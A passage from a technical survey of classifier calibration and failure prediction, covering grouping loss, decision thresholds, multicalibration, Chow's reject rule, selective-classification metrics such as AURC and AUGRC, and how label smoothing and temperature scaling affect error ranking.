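On ImageNet-R, the networks did better than their average on sketches and worse on tattoos, cartoons and embroidery, so a score that is right on average may be too low for a sketch and too high for a tattoo. On corrupted photographs, most of the more accurate networks had more grouping loss when every image had artificial snow than when each had a random type of corruption. The researchers suspect that errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when corruptions are mixed. They saw the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data in a text classifier, which had no measurable grouping loss on question topics it had trained on but a loss of 0.015 on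 new topics, both before and after recalibration.

These estimates are lower bounds, so they can show that a model has a problem but can't rule one out. A value near zero may only mean that the tree failed to find the right regions. The finding for ordinary ImageNet images is therefore weaker than the finding for ImageNet-R.

### What calibration is enough for

Calibration is useful to someone who must act on a score and knows nothing else about the case. Suppose that missing a melanoma is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, which counts as one unit of harm. If a calibrated model gives a group of lesions a melanoma probability of p, the expected harm is 1 − p for referring a lesion and 9p for discharging it, so referral is better when p is above 0.1. In general, the best threshold t is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss.

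Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that, for two-class problems, no rule based on the score alone can do better than recalibrating the score and applying this threshold. A user who has only the score therefore does best to treat the calibrated score as the true probability, even though it may not be.

Calibration also protects users whose payoffs the forecaster doesn't know. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a better Brier score leads to worse decisions. An event happens half the time. A forecaster always states a probability of 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.20. Always forecasting 50% would be calibrated but would score 0.25. A user must bet on each event. A bet on "yes" wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on "no" wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. With a constant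 forecast of 50%, the user always bets "yes" and earns 0.4 per round on average. A user who trusts the 0-or-1 forecasts bets "no" whenever the forecast is 0, and earns only 0.3.

The forecaster has useful information (a resolution of 0.09) but is overconfident. Recalibration would change the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8. Both are above the 0.1 threshold for betting "yes", so the user would again earn 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a user who follows the forecasts does worse than one who follows a constant forecast of the event's overall frequency by at most four times the total calibration error. This is a weak standard, since Model A's constant 0.70 meets it exactly.

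Someone with information beyond the score may make much better decisions. Suppose that 1,000 lesions all receive a calibrated melanoma probability of 5%. With a referral threshold of 10%, the clinic discharges all of them and misses 50 melanomas. Suppose also that 200 of the lesions have recently changed shape, which the model does not take into account, and that 21% of these are melanomas, compared with 1% of the other 800. The clinic should have referred those 200. Discharging them results in a loss of 378 units (42 missed melanomas at nine units each), while referring them would have resulted in a loss of 158 (158 unnecessary referrals at one unit each). The difference of 220 units is the regret caused by grouping loss.

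For a given score, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues proved limits on this regret that require only the calibrated probability r, the threshold t, the grouping loss G and the combined cost D of one false alarm and one miss. The upper limit on the average regret per case is:

(D / 2) × (√(G + (r − t)²) − |r − t|)

When r is below t, the lower limit is D × (G − r(t − r)), or zero if that is negative. In the lesion example, D is 10 and G is only 0.0064, yet the regret for 1,000 lesions must lie between 39 and 222 units. The actual regret is 220. Grouping loss matters most when the score is near the threshold, where a small difference in the true probability can change which decision is right.

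Miscalibration causes regret only when it puts the score on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold for referral is 10%, a model that predicts 40% when the true frequency is 60% still leads to the right referral. This may explain a result from the same paper, which tested six pretrained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets with 11 thresholds. ECE was a very poor predictor of how much recalibration improved decisions. An estimate of the regret from miscalibration, which accounts for the threshold, explained 88% of the variation in the gain from isotonic regression.

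More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Retraining the model's last layer did better, and so did training a second model on the inputs and the first model's scores. Both helped because they could use information that the scores had lost. However, one version of the two-model approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

### When errors differ in cost

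The guarantees so far apply to a single yes-or-no event. With more than two classes, top-label calibration is not enough for them to hold, because the loss from a decision can depend on classes the model didn't predict.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 lesions an 80% probability of being benign, 18% of being an atypical mole and 2% of being a melanoma. In fact, 80 are benign, 2 are atypical moles and 18 are melanomas. The classifier has perfect top-label calibration, since "benign" is right 80% of the time. With the costs above, and counting only melanomas as worth referring, the clinic expects a cost of 18 units if it discharges everyone and 98 if it refers everyone, so it discharges them. The true costs are 162 and 82, so the clinic should have referred everyone, and discharging them costs nine times what it expected.

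Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that top-label calibration supports exactly those decisions in which the user either names a class or says "I don't know", all wrong answers have the same loss, and "I don't know" has a fixed loss. Class-wise calibration supports a somewhat larger family, in which the user answers yes, no or "I don't know" about one class at a time, and false positives and false negatives can have different losses.

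Joint calibration supports every decision that depends only on the predicted probabilities, whatever the loss function, but the amount of data needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

### Stronger forms of calibration

Researchers have proposed several kinds of calibration that lie between these extremes or that use more than the score.

Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, requires the costs that users compute from the predictions to match the costs they actually face, on average:

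E[cost(ŷ, action)] = E[cost(y, action)]

Here y is the true class, ŷ is a class drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, and the action depends only on those probabilities. The equation must hold for every cost function in a chosen family and every decision rule that would be optimal for some cost function in that family. Users with these cost functions can then predict their average costs correctly, and none of them would lower those costs by using a rule designed for another cost function in the family.

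Limiting the number of actions makes this practical. If a clinic can only discharge, monitor or refer, it sorts predictions into three groups, and the probabilities need to be right on average only within those groups. The amount of data required then grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of actions and classes. The recalibration algorithm searches for the division of predictions among actions that has the largest gap between predicted and actual classes, shifts the predictions in each group to close the gap, and repeats the search.

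This search is the hard part, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximation they could optimise by gradient descent. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

On a skin-lesion dataset with seven categories, Zhao and colleagues simulated users with 500 random loss functions and three possible actions. About five rounds of the algorithm brought predicted losses much closer to actual losses but reduced the actual losses only slightly. The method also helped on ImageNet with up to 1,000 classes, but less. It therefore mainly improved users' estimates of the losses from their decisions, which is useful for planning but does little to identify errors.

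U-calibration measures how much users would regret following the forecasts, without requiring that probabilities match frequencies. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule, compared with always forecasting the event's overall frequency. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that this covers every user with bounded payoffs, because each such user's decision problem is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. Tiny changes in forecasts can raise calibration error from zero to a large value, but they have little effect on U-calibration error.

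U-calibration is also easier to achieve than ordinary calibration when someone forecasts events one by one and learns each outcome afterwards. Over T forecasts, the total U-calibration error can grow as slowly as √T, even for the most difficult sequence. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a proof that ordinary calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case, and a method that achieves T^(2/3). For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, these rates correspond to 1,000, about 1,500 and 10,000.

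Neither decision calibration nor U-calibration guarantees discrimination, since a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of each class satisfies both. Zhao and colleagues address this by ensuring that recalibration increases the model's squared error by no more than a small tolerance. This preserves information already in the model's predictions, but an uninformative model can still meet the requirement.

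Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, can do more because it looks at the inputs as well as the scores. It requires calibration within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap:

P(y = 1 | p(x) = p, x is in group g) = p, for every group g and every probability p

If the collection includes the group of lesions that have recently changed shape, the model can no longer give all 1,000 lesions a probability of 5%. It must give 21% to the 200 that have changed and 1% to the rest, which removes grouping loss and improves discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues also point to work by Gopalan and colleagues showing that, for many loss functions, multicalibrated predictions can compete with a reference class of models, not only with a constant forecast.

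Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues tested a simple method of this kind on their hate-speech data. It replaces each score with the observed frequency among inputs that have a similar score and a similar internal representation. The method took far less computation than retraining or adding a second model, but it improved decisions less.

Multicalibration needs a lot of data when groups are small. Suppose a group makes up 1% of patients and its scores are spread evenly over ten bins. Then only one held-out image in 1,000 falls into a given bin for that group. Estimating a melanoma rate of 21% with a standard error of three percentage points takes roughly 200 images per bin, which requires about 200,000 held-out images across all patients. One image can count towards several overlapping groups, so the size of the smallest group matters more than the number of groups.

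Smaller groups bring the scores closer to the true probabilities, but developers can't keep dividing patients until each one is a separate group. *Beyond calibration* notes that guarantees for individuals are impossible in general, because each individual has only one outcome and many probabilities could have produced it. Multicalibration therefore removes only the grouping loss that the chosen groups reveal. A multicalibrated model can still give the same score to patients whose risks differ for reasons that no group captures.

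## How is failure prediction done and scored?

Failure prediction uses a classifier f, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. The system answers an input x with f(x) if g(x) is at least τ, and rejects x otherwise. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) notes that this is the same operation as selective classification. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs.

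### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. Let η_k(x) be the true probability of class k given the input x. Choosing class k has an expected cost of 1 − η_k(x), so the best answer is the class with the highest true probability. Answering is worthwhile only if this cost is no higher than c, which gives the rule:

Answer if max η_k(x) ≥ 1 − c, and otherwise reject.

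C. K. Chow derived the optimal rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and recent work such as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still defines optimal rejection this way. If the penalty c for a rejection is 0.2 and the penalty for an error is 1, the system should answer when the top class has a true probability of at least 80%. With K classes, rejection is never optimal if c is above 1 − 1/K, because the top class always has a probability of at least 1/K.

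Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Answers to inputs at the threshold are wrong with probability c. If c is about 0.2, and lowering it slightly makes the system reject another 1% of all inputs, the share of inputs answered wrongly falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without checking any answers, provided that the probabilities are the true ones.

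When errors have different costs, the system should reject an input if every answer has an expected cost above c. With the melanoma costs used earlier (nine units for a miss and one for an unnecessary referral), suppose a dermatologist can also review the image for half a unit. Review then has the lowest expected cost when the true probability of melanoma is between about 0.06 and 0.5. A lesion that is 90% likely to be benign goes to the dermatologist, while one that is 55% likely to be a melanoma goes straight to referral.

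Some users can't assign a penalty to rejection but can set a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best policy has the same form in all three cases, and only the threshold differs. If many inputs have exactly the threshold risk, the system may have to accept some of them at random to meet the target. The result covers any fixed classifier, even one that is far from optimal. The ideal confidence score is the true probability that the classifier's answer is right, or any other score that ranks the inputs in the same order.

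*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep networks. But Chow's rule doesn't need exact values. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and c = 0.2, the system answers whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

Errors in estimated probabilities matter when they put an input on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when there are such errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The classifier in the section on calibration labelled 100 lesions "benign, 80%" and was right about 90, and labelled another 100 "melanoma, 80%" and was right about 70. If a rejection counts as 0.25 of an error, a single threshold of 0.75 accepts all 200 answers. A higher threshold for melanoma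 alone would reject those 100 predictions, which counts as 25 errors instead of the 30 made by accepting them.

### Measuring a confidence score

Several metrics summarise a confidence score over all thresholds. Models A and B from the previous section can illustrate them. Both models are right seven times out of ten. Model A's confidence is always 0.70, while Model B's is 0.99 on its right answers and 0.90 on its wrong ones. One of the metrics, AUROC, is 0.5 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

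FPR95 is the share of wrong answers that the system accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of the right ones.

AUPR-error is the area under a curve of precision (the share of rejected answers that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong answers that the system rejects). Random scores give an AUPR-error roughly equal to the error rate. Some papers also report AUPR-success, which treats correct answers as the ones to find.

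The other metrics start from the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. To draw it, researchers sort the answers by confidence, accept only the most confident one, then the top two, and so on. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed the area under this curve, AURC, in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. On a test set, AURC is the average of the selective risks at all the coverage levels. For Model B, the figures are:

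| Coverage | 10% to 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| Generalised risk | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

The ten selective risks add up to 0.647, so Model B's AURC is 0.065. Model A gives every answer the same score, so any subset of its answers is wrong 30% of the time on average, and its AURC is 0.30.

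Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes errors, because the system must accept its wrong answers as coverage approaches 100%. Geifman and colleagues therefore defined the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy. For a large test set with an error rate of r, this minimum is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). For ten answers with three errors, the exact minimum is 0.065. Model B's AURC equals this minimum, so its E-AURC is zero.

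Generalised risk, the last row of the table, is the share of all inputs that are accepted and misclassified. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced the area under its curve, AUGRC, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Averaged over the ten coverage levels, AUGRC is 0.06 for Model B and 0.165 for Model A, whose generalised risk rises steadily from 0.03 to 0.30.

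| Metric | Better | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, right against wrong | Higher | 0.5 | 1 |
| FPR95 | Lower | 1 | 0 |
| AUPR-error | Higher | 0.30 | 1 |
| AURC | Lower | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| E-AURC | Lower | 0.235 | 0 |
| AUGRC | Lower | 0.165 | 0.06 |

For large test sets, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

This is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The formula gives 0.15 for Model A and 0.045 for Model B. Both values are 0.015 below the ten-level averages because the formula treats coverage as continuous.

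### The softmax baseline and its rivals

Treating softmax outputs as true probabilities turns Chow's rule into a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Geifman and colleagues trace this use of a neural network's outputs to Cordella and others (1995). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the MSP the standard baseline. It tested the MSP on images, text and speech, and proposed common tasks and metrics.

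They found that the MSP was a poor measure of confidence but useful for ranking answers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the average MSP of wrong answers was 80%, yet the AUROC was 0.93. On the harder CIFAR-100, the AUROC was lower, at 0.87, but AUPR-error was higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.43, because the classifier got 21% of the images wrong rather than 5%. Values of AUPR-error therefore aren't comparable between classifiers with different error rates.

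Other methods use information that the top probability leaves out. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by how the rejector, the part that rejects inputs, relates to the classifier. A separate rejector, such as DERM's check for blurry photographs, receives only the input, so it can't use the classifier's pattern of mistakes. A dependent rejector uses the classifier's outputs or internal features, and developers can add one to an existing model. An integrated rejector is trained together with the classifier, which can improve both but may require a new training algorithm.

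**Distance to the training data.** The Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compares the classifier's answer with the nearest training examples:

1. For each class, remove the training examples in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
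3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first.

If a lesion labelled benign is 2 units from the nearest benign example and 6 from the nearest example of another class, its Trust Score is 6/2 = 3. If the distances are 4 and 2, the score is 2/4 = 0.5, so another label may fit better. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the label is right, because even the best possible classifier makes errors where classes overlap.

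Distances also become less informative in high-dimensional spaces. Corbière, Thome and colleagues found in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) that the Trust Score had a slightly higher AUROC than the MSP for a simple network on handwritten digits (0.975 against 0.971), but a lower one on CIFAR-10 (0.885 against 0.915). A later method, in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), combines similarity to nearby training examples with the classifier's own output.

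**Learned confidence.** Corbière and colleagues proposed predicting the true class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Suppose a classifier gives a melanoma a 60% probability of being benign, 30% of being an atypical mole and 10% of being a melanoma. The MSP is 60%, but the true class probability is 10%. The classifier's answer is always right when the true class probability is above 1/2 and always wrong when it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Between these values, it can be either.

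The correct class is unknown for new inputs, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the true class probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. They froze the classifier and fed its internal features into five new layers. They trained these layers to minimise the squared difference between their output and the true class probability on the training images, then fine-tuned a copy of the classifier's feature layers for the same purpose. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.921 and lowered FPR95, the share of wrong answers accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of the right ones, from 47.5% to 44.9%.

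The true class probability has a limitation that better training wouldn't remove. ConfidNet is trained with squared error, so a perfectly trained one would predict the average true class probability for each input. This can rank images wrongly even if the classifier's probabilities are exactly correct. If the classifier gives two classes 50% each for one image, the average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. If it gives one class 60% and four classes 10% each for another, the average is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. ConfidNet would therefore rank the second image lower, although the classifier's answer is more likely to be right for that image, while the MSP would rank the two correctly here.

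### Too few errors to learn from

A learned failure predictor needs examples of failure, but a large network gets nearly all its training images right. In experiments by Corbière and colleagues, a CIFAR-100 classifier was 96% accurate on its training images and 66% accurate on held-out ones. The few training errors are also a poor sample of the errors the classifier will make on new images.

Training the failure predictor on held-out data doesn't always help. Corbière and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and trained ConfidNet on those instead. AUPR-error rose slightly on CIFAR-100, from 0.737 to 0.739, but fell on every other dataset. For the simple digit classifier, it dropped from 0.573 to 0.334. That classifier was more than 97% accurate, so the held-out images contained no more errors than the training set did. Holding out more images would provide more errors but leave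 fewer images for training the classifier.

Training a failure predictor to estimate the true class probability makes better use of the data than training it on "right" or "wrong" labels, because the probability distinguishes a barely correct prediction from a clearly correct one. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had an AUPR-error of 0.499 when trained on the true class probability and 0.480 when trained on the labels.

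Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of errors needed by learning a simpler score. Their method, in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learns one weight d_ij for each pair of classes and computes the uncertainty of a prediction as:

s(x) = Σ_i Σ_j d_ij × p_i(x) × p_j(x)

The weight is high if the two classes both receive probability more often in wrong predictions than in right ones. For example, if a classifier often confuses atypical moles with melanomas, a small probability of melanoma can raise the uncertainty more when the predicted label is "atypical mole" than when it is another label. An exact formula gives the weights from only hundreds or a few thousand held-out examples. The method had the best FPR95 in 11 of 20 experiments, although the competing methods had similar AUROCs.

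Another approach uses the history of training, because an image that the finished network classifies correctly may have been difficult at first. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tracks how often the network classifies each image correctly during training. Its Correctness Ranking Loss compares pairs of images. If the network classified one image correctly 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, the loss for that pair is zero only if the network's confidence is at least 0.3 higher on the first image.

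The network almost always classifies most training images correctly, so many pairs contain little information. The required gap gives more weight to pairs that differ a lot in difficulty. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the AURC of a 110-layer ResNet from 0.0091 to 0.0060 with almost no change in accuracy. Dropout at prediction time did slightly better, at 0.0055, but it needs several passes per image, while a network trained with the ranking loss needs one.

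On CIFAR-100, Geifman and colleagues also found that the MSP's ranking of the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence improved for a while during training and then deteriorated, until the final network was among the worst. Its ranking of the 5,000 images with the lowest confidence kept improving to the end. They therefore took the confidence scores of easy images from earlier snapshots of the network, but still used the final network to choose the class.

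### When metrics reward the wrong method

AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a classifier makes. This doesn't matter if every score applies to the same classifier, but some methods change the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues warn that such a method can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 answers right, with an AUROC of 0.8. A new training method makes ten more answers wrong but gives them the lowest confidence. If the ranking of the other answers doesn't change, the original ten errors still have an AUROC of 0.8 against the right answers, and the ten new ones have an AUROC of 1. The overall AUROC rises to 0.9, although the classifier now makes twice as many errors. AUGRC, for which lower is better, gets worse, rising from 0.023 to 0.036.

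Jaeger and colleagues found a similar effect when comparing ConfidNet with the MSP averaged over dropout passes. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the better AURC, which reflects both accuracy and ranking, on both datasets (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100). In their wider comparison, which also included shifted inputs, none of the published methods consistently beat the softmax baselines.

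They recommended AURC as the main metric for this reason. A year later Traub and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that paper, argued that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. A single error ranked first makes the selective risk 100% at the lowest coverage, 50% at the next, and so on. With N answers, an error at rank t adds (1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) to AURC. Among ten answers, moving an error from second place to first raises AURC by 0.1, while moving one from tenth to ninth raises it by 0.011. Both moves raise AUGRC by 0.01.

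Three sets of ten answers show the consequences:

| Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5th and 6th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4th, 5th and 6th | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The first two systems have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the second has half the AURC. The third has lower accuracy and AUROC than the first, but a better AURC.

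Traub and colleagues saw the same reversal on CIFAR-10. They compared a score from Deep Gamblers, a training method with a learned option to abstain, with the entropy of predictions averaged over dropout passes. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but AURC favoured dropout. A few confident errors, out of 446 errors in total, caused large peaks in the risk-coverage curve of Deep Gamblers. These errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC partly penalised Deep Gamblers for faults in the dataset.

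These reversals were common enough to affect benchmark results. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. The rankings were stable under both metrics across 500 random resamples of each test set, so the differences are probably not due to chance.

Franc and colleagues describe AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. It gives more weight to errors at the top of the confidence ranking, which is reasonable for a hospital that will automate only its most confident 5% of cases. But few users would give 1% coverage the same weight as 90%, and AUGRC is easier to interpret as a general measure of undetected errors. If a hospital knows its likely range of coverage, averaging over that range alone is more informative than the full area under either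 curve.

E-AURC has the same weighting as AURC, and later studies found that it still depends on accuracy, although it was designed to isolate ranking. Subtracting the best possible AUGRC from the measured AUGRC leaves (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, so anyone who knows the accuracy can calculate the AUROC exactly.

### Rounding errors in the softmax baseline

Rounding can also make the MSP look worse than it is. If the top logit exceeds all the others by more than about 17, the MSP is so close to 1 that a standard 32-bit floating-point number rounds it to 1. Suppose one two-class prediction has a gap of 18 between its logits and another has a gap of 25. The probabilities of the second class are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but both MSPs round to exactly 1, so the predictions are tied even though their logit gaps are clearly different.

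Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and the baseline's performance dropped. They then found that 32-bit numbers also caused substantial damage, especially for highly accurate and confident networks. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 98.8%, the results were:

| Precision | MSPs wrongly rounded to 1 | AUROC, right against wrong | AURC |
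|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 0.693 | 0.0076 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 0.859 | 0.0035 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 0.949 | 0.0010 |

The classifier and its logits were otherwise the same. The convolutional network's AUROC on the same dataset was 0.937 with both 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, because only 1.5% of its scores rounded to 1 at 32 bits.

A new method can therefore appear to beat the MSP on a Vision Transformer only because it avoids the rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax function, or first dividing them by a temperature large enough to keep the probabilities distinct.

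## Does calibrating a model help it predict its failures?

Calibrating a classifier usually does little to improve failure prediction and can make it much worse. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model, barely changes how the model's predictions rank by confidence. Some training methods improve calibration but damage this ranking, because they lower confidence in correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

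### Tests of three training methods

Zhu and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network (ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two smaller ResNets on ImageNet. They ranked predictions by the MSP and compared ordinary training with methods known to improve calibration, including these three:

- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.
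- Label smoothing takes a share α of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target for the correct class is 0.91.
- Focal loss multiplies the log loss of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a constant. Examples that the network already classifies confidently then count for less.

The methods did improve calibration. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the ECE of ResNet110 from 15.0% to 5.7%, but its AURC stayed about the same, at 89.7 compared with 89.1 (AURC and AUGRC are multiplied by 1,000 in this section, and lower values are better). On CIFAR-10, the results for ResNet110 were:

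| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, right against wrong | FPR95 | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 | 43.3% | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 40.7% | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 46.0% | 25.9 | 12.6 |
| Focal loss | 93.9% | 0.907 | 41.4% | 9.9 | 7.3 |

The AUGRC values are approximations derived from accuracy and AUROC. Label smoothing raised AURC by 172% and AUGRC by about 80%, while mixup raised them by 71% and 20%. AURC therefore exaggerates the harm, but AUGRC also shows it. Mixup slightly lowered FPR95 on all three networks. AURC gives most weight to the most confident predictions, so mixup probably raised it by placing some errors among them. On ImageNet, the calibration methods also ranked errors worse than ordinary training did.

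There were exceptions on CIFAR-100, where mixup lowered the AURC of ResNet110 from 89.1 to 87.4 and that of DenseNet from 66.1 to 63.8. AUROC fell very slightly in both cases, so the gain came from accuracy, which rose from 73% to about 75% for ResNet110, and not from better ranking. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) also tested a fourth network type, ConvMixer, in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. In that version, mixup lowered AURC on three of the four networks on CIFAR-100. Someone who wants fewer undetected errors might reasonably choose mixup for such a task, even though it doesn't make errors easier to find.

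### How training can damage the ranking

Calibration and failure prediction have different goals. As Zhu and colleagues point out, ECE is lowest when each confidence level contains the right mixture of correct and wrong predictions, whereas failure prediction works best when no level contains both.

An overconfident network can reduce its ECE by becoming less confident about everything, including easy examples. In the same experiments, mixup and label smoothing lowered the overall ECE but raised the ECE of the correct predictions, which became underconfident. The researchers argue that this erases information about which examples are hard, and in a later paper they describe the result as a higher grouping loss.

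However, lower confidence doesn't by itself change how predictions rank. If a network fitted smoothed labels perfectly, it would give its top class a probability of (1 − α)q + α/K, where q is the true probability that the prediction is right, α is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. This still rises with q. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, therefore looked for the cause of the worse ranking in inputs that the network fits badly.

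Their explanation starts from the way training changes the logits. With ordinary labels, the average gradient of the log loss for the top logit is p − q, where p is the network's probability for its top class. Training lowers the logit when this is positive and raises it when it is negative. With smoothed labels, the gradient is p − (1 − α)q − α/K. Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra downward push from label smoothing:

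α(q − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the extra downward push is 0.09 if the prediction is certain to be right, 0.02 if it has a 30% chance of being right, and −0.01, a slight upward push, if it is certain to be wrong. Label smoothing therefore restrains confidence most when the prediction is most likely to be right. If the network is already too confident in a wrong prediction, that prediction can end up ranked above correct ones. Xia and colleagues present this as a potential explanation.

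They also tested label smoothing more directly than the earlier studies. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, changing only the strength of smoothing, α, between runs. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy in some cases when the model answered everything, but as coverage fell, selective risk soon became higher than with ordinary labels. Stronger smoothing did more damage. To keep the error on accepted images within 1%, every ImageNet model trained with smoothing had to reject almost all images. In one street scene, the pixel classifiers trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but the one trained without it was much less certain.

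Xia and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some very accurate pretrained classifiers did poorly at selective classification in earlier benchmarks. Many of those models came from public collections whose training recipes are designed for accuracy and include label smoothing.

### Why temperature scaling barely matters

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how the MSP ranks predictions. If d is the gap between the two logits, the MSP is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), which rises with d at every temperature. AUROC, AURC and AUGRC therefore stay the same.

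With more classes, the predicted class stays the same but two inputs can change places:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, −20 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 8, 5.2, 5.2 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The first input has one close rival to the top class, and the second has two that are slightly further away. At very low temperatures, only the gap between the two highest logits matters, which is 2 for the first input and 2.8 for the second. At very high temperatures, the MSP is approximately

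1/K + (z_max − z_mean) / (KT)

so the ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits. That distance is 10 for the first input and about 1.9 for the second.

Such reversals had little effect in practice. When Zhu and colleagues tested their three network types on both CIFAR datasets, fitting the temperature on held-out images lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.018. When they fitted it on the test images, which a real user couldn't do, AUROC rose by at most about 0.002.

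### Why some papers report gains

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, argue that suitable calibration can help detect failures. They tested a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and measured its accuracy after sending the most uncertain images to an expert. Ordinary temperature scaling and their own variant both beat the uncalibrated model. The network trained with label smoothing began with the highest accuracy but fell behind once 5% of the images went to the expert.

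The result for label smoothing therefore agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues. The gain from temperature scaling may depend partly on the score, because Ao and colleagues ranked predictions by entropy instead of the MSP. Entropy uses all the class probabilities, and its ranking can also change with temperature when there are more than two classes. Ao and colleagues plotted accuracy curves but didn't give the areas under them, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other results.

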